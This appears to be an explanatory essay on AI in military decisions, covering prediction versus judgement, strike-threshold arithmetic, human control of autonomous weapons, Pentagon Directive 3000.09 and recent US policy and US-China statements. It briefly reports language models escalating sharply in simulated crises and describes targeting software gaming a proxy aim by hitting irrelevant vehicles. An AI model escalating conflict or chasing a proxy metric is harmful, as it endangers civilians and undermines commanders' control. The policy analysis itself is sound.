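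Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, treat AI as a technology that makes prediction easy. They define prediction as any use of available data to fill in missing information, which includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting an attack. Commanders exercise judgement when they set objectives and limits, such as rules of engagement, which define when soldiers may use force.

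When predictions become easier to make, armies make more of them, and somebody has to decide what to do about each one. In their later article, Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that more prediction increases the need for good data and clear judgement. Both are hard to come by in war, because enemies hide and deceive, and because allies, generals and voters disagree about what they are fighting for.

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) puts the argument into a mathematical model. Suppose the captain of a patrol boat sees a vessel cross a disputed line at sea. The vessel is equally likely to be a fishing boat or a disguised naval ship. The captain can leave it alone, which is worth 0, or turn it back. Until somebody works out the political consequences, turning back either kind of vessel is equally likely to be worth 1 or −2.

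| What the captain knows | Average result |
|---|---|
| Neither the kind of vessel nor the consequences | 0 |
| The kind of vessel (prediction) | 0 |
| The consequences for each kind (judgement) | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.5 |

With prediction alone, the captain knows which kind of vessel it is but lets it pass, because turning it back is worth −0.5 on average. A captain who has only judgement turns the vessel back only if that would be right for both kinds, which happens one time in four. Prediction therefore adds nothing here without judgement and 0.25 with it.

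The result depends on how little the captain knew about the consequences. If everyone had agreed beforehand that it was right to turn back a naval ship and wrong to turn back a fishing boat, prediction alone would have achieved the full 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues found that prediction and judgement reinforce each other only when the expected payoffs in different situations are fairly similar before anyone has thought about them. Missile defence is a military exception, since a crew already knows it should stop a missile that is about to hit it.

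Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks along similar lines.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement easy to define | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Judgement difficult | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

The strike on the school in Minab fits the "automation is risky" cell quite well, whatever part software played in it, because the rule against attacking schools was clear but the data were wrong.

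The difficulty of the judgement also affects who makes it. A general who can define in advance exactly when to act can govern thousands of cases with one decision, which concentrates power at the top. When each case needs fresh thought, power shifts to junior officers, who must understand local politics and know when to distrust the software. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the second pattern to be more common in war. They also expect enemies to respond by attacking human judgement, for instance with disinformation or by dividing allies, which could make wars longer and less decisive.

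This argument concerns the value of judgement, and an army may still not have enough of it. Software can multiply an army's predictions in weeks, while training officers takes years. The model also assumes that only people can judge. Agrawal and his co-authors defended this assumption in 2017 by arguing that no AI could yet work out people's values beyond simple experiments in closed settings. Language models now routinely answer questions about values, so the assumption needs a new defence.

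### From a forecast to an order

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast does not tell a government what to do. Suppose the chance that a neighbour is about to attack is p, and the government can either strike first or wait. A needless strike costs F, a missed attack costs M, and the right choice costs nothing. The average losses are then

striking: (1 − p) × F

waiting: p × M

Striking is better when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which means when

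p > F / (F + M).

Two governments with the same forecast can therefore reach opposite decisions.

| | Cost of a needless strike (F) | Cost of a missed attack (M) | Strike only if the chance exceeds | Order at a forecast of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | Wait |
| Government B | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | Strike |

A more accurate model might move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 without changing either government's order. The governments disagree about how bad each mistake would be. Historical data may help to estimate how many people would die on each side, but it cannot determine how much weight a government should give to foreign civilians compared with its own soldiers.

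Better forecasts narrow the disagreement. At a forecast of 0.05 both governments would wait, and at 0.95 both would strike. If machines could push most forecasts close to 0 or 1, the exact values of F and M would rarely matter. But in a crisis, forecasts are least likely to be that certain while there is still time to act.

The formula also simplifies real decisions by assuming that a strike made in time prevents all the harm, and that p is the chance of an attack if the government does nothing. A real strike might fail, or start a larger war than the one it was meant to prevent. Including these possibilities would require more forecasts and more values, and people would still have to supply the values.

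### Reasons for human direction

The threshold calculation supports human direction because F and M have to express what somebody values, and a machine has no stake of its own in whether a city survives. This would hold even if machines became much better forecasters. But a person may not have to state those values each time, because a machine could apply values that people gave it earlier or estimate them from what people do.

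Accountability is a separate reason to keep human judgement in military decisions, because a court can try an officer but cannot usefully punish a program. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Even if forecasts were accurate, victims and citizens would still want someone to answer for the remaining mistakes. But blaming an officer is fair only if that officer could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Accountability is therefore a good argument for systems that commanders understand and can stop, but a weak one for having a tired lieutenant approve a machine's decisions every few seconds.

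Political legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide. In a democracy, voters choose the leaders who may order the use of force, and those leaders answer to the voters. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) traces public trust in the American armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process. Even a machine that perfectly predicted what citizens wanted would lack this authority, just as an accurate opinion poll does not replace an election. The argument is weaker in a dictatorship, where citizens never chose the person giving the orders.

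Legitimacy also bears on the limits companies build into their products. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon took unprecedented coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026. Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. NSPM-11, signed that June, tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. An elected government has a stronger claim than a company to decide how its army fights, but that claim does not oblige a company to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe or show that the government's own limits are adequate.

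The remaining reason for human direction is competence in new situations. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machines do not understand why a prediction matters or when it stops mattering. A person may notice that enemy tank crews are surrendering and that an order to destroy their tanks no longer makes sense. This is a claim about ability, so evidence can overturn it. AI systems already match the best human forecasters on average, and people also misjudge new situations, often by relying on precedent. If machines became reliably better than people at recognising unfamiliar situations, this reason would disappear, but values, accountability and legitimacy would still support human direction.

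### The case for giving machines more of the decision

People set aims badly when they are frightened or exhausted, and leaders have often ignored accurate forecasts that conflicted with their plans. International relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes have suggested that AI could steady leaders in a nuclear crisis, as a complement to their judgement.

Suppose Government A decided in a calm month that it would strike only if the chance of attack exceeded 0.8. In the crisis the forecast is 0.5, but the president has not slept for two days and wants to strike. By the government's own values, the expected loss is 2 from striking and 0.5 from waiting. Software that displayed the earlier decision next to the forecast might prompt the president to reconsider. However, the president may have a good reason for the change, such as learning that the neighbour's missiles can now reach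 the capital, which would raise M. The software could not easily distinguish a reasoned change of mind from panic. Language models have also escalated sharply in some simulated crises, so their advice may be aggressive even when its tone is calm.

Machines may also be able to learn people's values. If a general would strike at a 30% chance of attack but not at 20%, the general's threshold lies between the two. This implies that the general considers the harm of a needless strike (F) to be between about 0.25 and 0.43 times the harm of failing to strike before an attack (M). A program could ask a commander about hundreds of invented cases like this and estimate the values behind the answers more consistently than the commander could state them.

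It is much harder to learn values from real decisions. Suppose a general ordered a strike when the official forecast was 30%. The general may consider needless strikes fairly harmless, or may have distrusted the forecast and thought the real chance was 90%. The first explanation implies that the machine should strike readily, and the second that it should not. Nuclear crises provide hardly any decisions to learn from. Even a correct estimate of what a president would want is only another prediction, and the president would still have to approve it for the decision to be legitimate.

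Speed is the most practical argument for letting machines fire without approval for each shot. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, an officer who must approve each interception has three seconds to decide. The main American policy on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), allows for this by exempting some defensive systems from its special senior review. The exemption applies if an operator supervises the system and it fires at objects such as missiles, during attacks that leave very little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. The values are easy to define here, because letting a missile hit a ship full of people is nearly always worse than wasting an interceptor. The danger is that the system could mistake an airliner or a friendly jet for a missile.

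CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, extends the argument to attacks. Most drones depend on a radio link to a human operator, and many become useless when the enemy jams it. If a force requires a person to approve every target, the enemy can therefore disarm it by jamming. Bondar and Mande also report that a single small attack drone can need three to six people. They argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine.

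The military pressure is real, but Bondar and Mande give inconsistent evidence on how far Russia has gone. They state that nobody has yet fielded a drone with full autonomy from start to finish, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. They want American forces to begin in their own training areas, where mistakes would do far less harm than in a war. Even when the link is jammed, a drone need not choose its own target, since an operator could select the target before launch and leave only the last part of the flight to software.

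### Turning a commander's intent into machine instructions

Armies have long dealt with broken communications by telling subordinates the purpose of an operation, which officers call the commander's intent. A captain who knows the purpose is to protect a bridge can abandon the planned route when it floods and still do something useful. The captain fills the gaps in the order with training, common sense and knowledge of what the commander would never accept.

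Software needs the gaps in a directive filled in advance. A commander might, for example, want to stop a column of enemy tanks from reaching a bridge before Thursday, while refugees are using the same roads.

| Part of the directive | What a captain might hear | What a drone's software might need |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep the tanks away from the bridge | Disable listed vehicles, nearest to the bridge first |
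| Permitted targets | The column that scouts found this morning | Vehicles matching six stored images |
| Confidence threshold | Be sure before you fire | At least 95% probability of a match |
| Time and area | Tonight, east of the river | 22:00 to 04:00, within marked coordinates |
| Conditions for stopping | Hold fire if refugees are close | Break off if it detects a person within 200 metres, or loses its position |

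Every number in the last column depends on a judgement about how bad one error is compared with the other. If F is now the harm of hitting the wrong vehicle and M the harm of letting a tank go, a threshold of 95% is correct only if F is 19 times M, because 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95. For a threshold of 99%, F must be 99 times M. A commander who picks 95% because it sounds careful has still chosen a ratio, perhaps without realising it. One threshold is also unlikely to suit both an empty field and a road full of families.

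The threshold also applies to each shot separately. If a hundred drones each fire once at exactly 95% confidence, and the software is well calibrated, about five will hit the wrong target. If the software was trained on summer images and the battle takes place in snow, the number could be much higher while the displayed confidence stays the same.

The list of permitted targets can fail even when the software identifies everything correctly. Directive 3000.09 defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular tank formation counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* tests this definition with a swarm of drones that a brigade launches at a formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time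 the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or who would be responsible if they broke the laws of war.

A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the original group could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. That circle may contain other tanks, including some whose crews want to surrender. A captain would probably call the commander or work out what the commander would want. The software will apply whatever rule its designers gave it for poor matches, and the commander may never have heard of that rule. The engineer who wrote it years earlier may therefore have made part of the commander's decision.

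The directive requires weapons to complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of commanders and operators, and otherwise to stop or get further input from an operator. This works if the software can recognise that it has reached a limit. A clock and a map are enough to detect that time has run out or that a drone has crossed a river. Detecting that a formation has broken up is much harder, and jamming may cut the drone off from its operator, in which case stopping is the only option that complies with the directive.

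The aim is the hardest part of a directive to write down. If a commander wants to keep a bridge safe but the software counts disabled vehicles, it could score well by hitting broken-down tanks that were never going to reach the bridge. American leaders may have made a similar mistake in Iran if they took the number of strikes as a sign that they were winning. A human staff can make this error as easily as a machine, though a machine will repeat it faster.

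### When software shapes the aims

The division between machines that predict and people who judge also becomes less clear when software proposes plans. Just Security describes "agentic warfare", an idea from the company Scale AI in which AI agents would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and offer commanders courses of action. A commander who chooses from such a list still exercises judgement, but only over the options on it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that leaders under pressure may receive lists of options generated by algorithms that leave out more creative solutions.

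Leaving out an option can change an order even when the forecast and the values are correct. Suppose a needless strike and a missed attack each carry a loss of 4, and the chance of attack is 0.6. The government could also move its aircraft to distant airfields, which carries a loss of 0.2 and reduces an attack's damage from 4 to 1.

| Option | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Wait | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |
| Strike | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |
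| Move the aircraft | 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 |

If the software lists only waiting and striking, the government strikes. If it also lists moving the aircraft, the government moves them instead, and striking becomes the best choice only when the chance of attack exceeds 0.76. Human staffs also overlook options, and a good program might suggest some of them. As a safeguard, officers could write down their own options before they look at the software's list.

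Forecasts can also influence which aims seem worthwhile. A program may estimate the effect of bombing 50 radar stations with some confidence but offer little indication of how to make a hostile government negotiate. If planners see a 90% chance of success for the first aim and no clear estimate for the second, they may favour bombing the radars, although destroying them might do nothing to end the war. Advice can even change people's moral choices, as it did when advisers told the cadets whom to sacrifice.

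The present directive does not cover most of this software, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. Bondar and Mande want to close that gap by treating software as an autonomous weapon in its own right if it can select targets and direct force without further human intervention. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. The House draft would go further than their proposal in this respect, since a planning tool can influence a decision without being able to fire at anything. A rule that covered every planning tool would also cover programs that schedule fuel trucks, so it would need to specify which kinds of planning it applies to.

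### Thresholds and stops set before the fighting

Under one proposed compromise, commanders would choose thresholds and automatic stops before a war starts, while they are rested and have time to disagree, with lawyers and political leaders present. The software would then apply their choices at full speed. An investigator could later compare every shot with the written rule, which is much easier than working out what a frightened officer was thinking.

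Kimball similarly recommends that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks" in their command systems to block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The simplest firebreak would be a list of places that software may never target, such as missile silos. A rule for air bases that hold both ordinary bombers and nuclear weapons would be harder to write, particularly as states have good reason not to reveal which bases hold both.

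A threshold chosen in advance is only as reliable as the forecasts that later trigger it. Raven Sentry's strongest warnings somewhat overstated the chance of an attack, so a force with a threshold of 0.8 would have acted when the real chance was below 0.8. Commanders can correct for this when they have a long record of similar cases, as in Afghanistan, but not before the first crisis of a new kind.

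Opponents can also learn the rules. If a state strikes whenever its software puts the chance of attack at 80%, an enemy who understands the software may prepare an attack while keeping the estimate at 79%. If a missile battery pauses for human approval after every ten shots, an attacker may send ten cheap drones and then the missiles. Keeping the figures secret helps for a while, but it also hides them from the public and from an enemy who might act more cautiously if it knew the limits.

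Values can also change for good reasons during a war. A threshold for sinking unidentified boats that seemed right in peacetime may seem reckless once refugees start crossing the same water, or too strict after a suicide boat hits a ship. If commanders can change the settings whenever they like, the settings will restrain them least when they are most frightened or rushed, as when American commanders bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike. But permanently fixed settings would leave wartime decisions to the people who chose them, who are no longer involved.

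A force could reduce this problem by making it easier to tighten the rules than to loosen them. Any officer on duty might be able to stop an attack at once, while raising the number of automatic shots or lowering the confidence threshold would require two senior people and an hour's delay. This arrangement suits planned attacks on buildings, which will usually still be there after a delay, but not missile defence, where an unnecessary stop could let a missile through and kill everyone on board a ship. Commanders would need separate rules for the two, and a way to rehearse both against officers trying to exploit them.

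### What the official texts require

No current American rule requires a person to approve every target. Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions about force, but it does not define that phrase. Just Security notes that American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the situation.

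The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces use it. Among other things, they must check that its design and the training of its operators allow for human judgement. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

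Officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person approves each attack, which the directive does not require. A commander who activates a weapon, sets its limits and lets it choose among the targets it finds may well be exercising an "appropriate" level of judgement.

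The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the text was last updated in January 2023. NSPM-11 ordered a new version within 90 days of 5 June 2026, or by 3 September, and a review every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest version the Pentagon has published. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a rapid rewrite cut testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement.

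Congress may put some of these rules into law. Liang reports that a Senate committee's draft of the defence bill, approved in June, would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but explain it in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. These provisions may have changed in the negotiated bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December.

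After US President Biden and Chinese President Xi met in Peru in November 2024, the White House announced that both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it set up no inspections. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the software that detects an attack, estimates its size or lists possible responses. Kimball considers the general principle of keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definitions or ways to hold each other to it.

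A newer understanding is broader but even less precise. On 20 November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him as saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the agreement more narrowly as covering major military decisions, and adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

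"Involved" is a much weaker condition than "in control". An officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target has been involved in the decision. If "military decisions" includes every interception, some existing missile defences would break the agreement whenever they fired automatically, unless choosing the firing mode beforehand counts as involvement. It is unclear from Bessent's account whether these systems would break the agreement.
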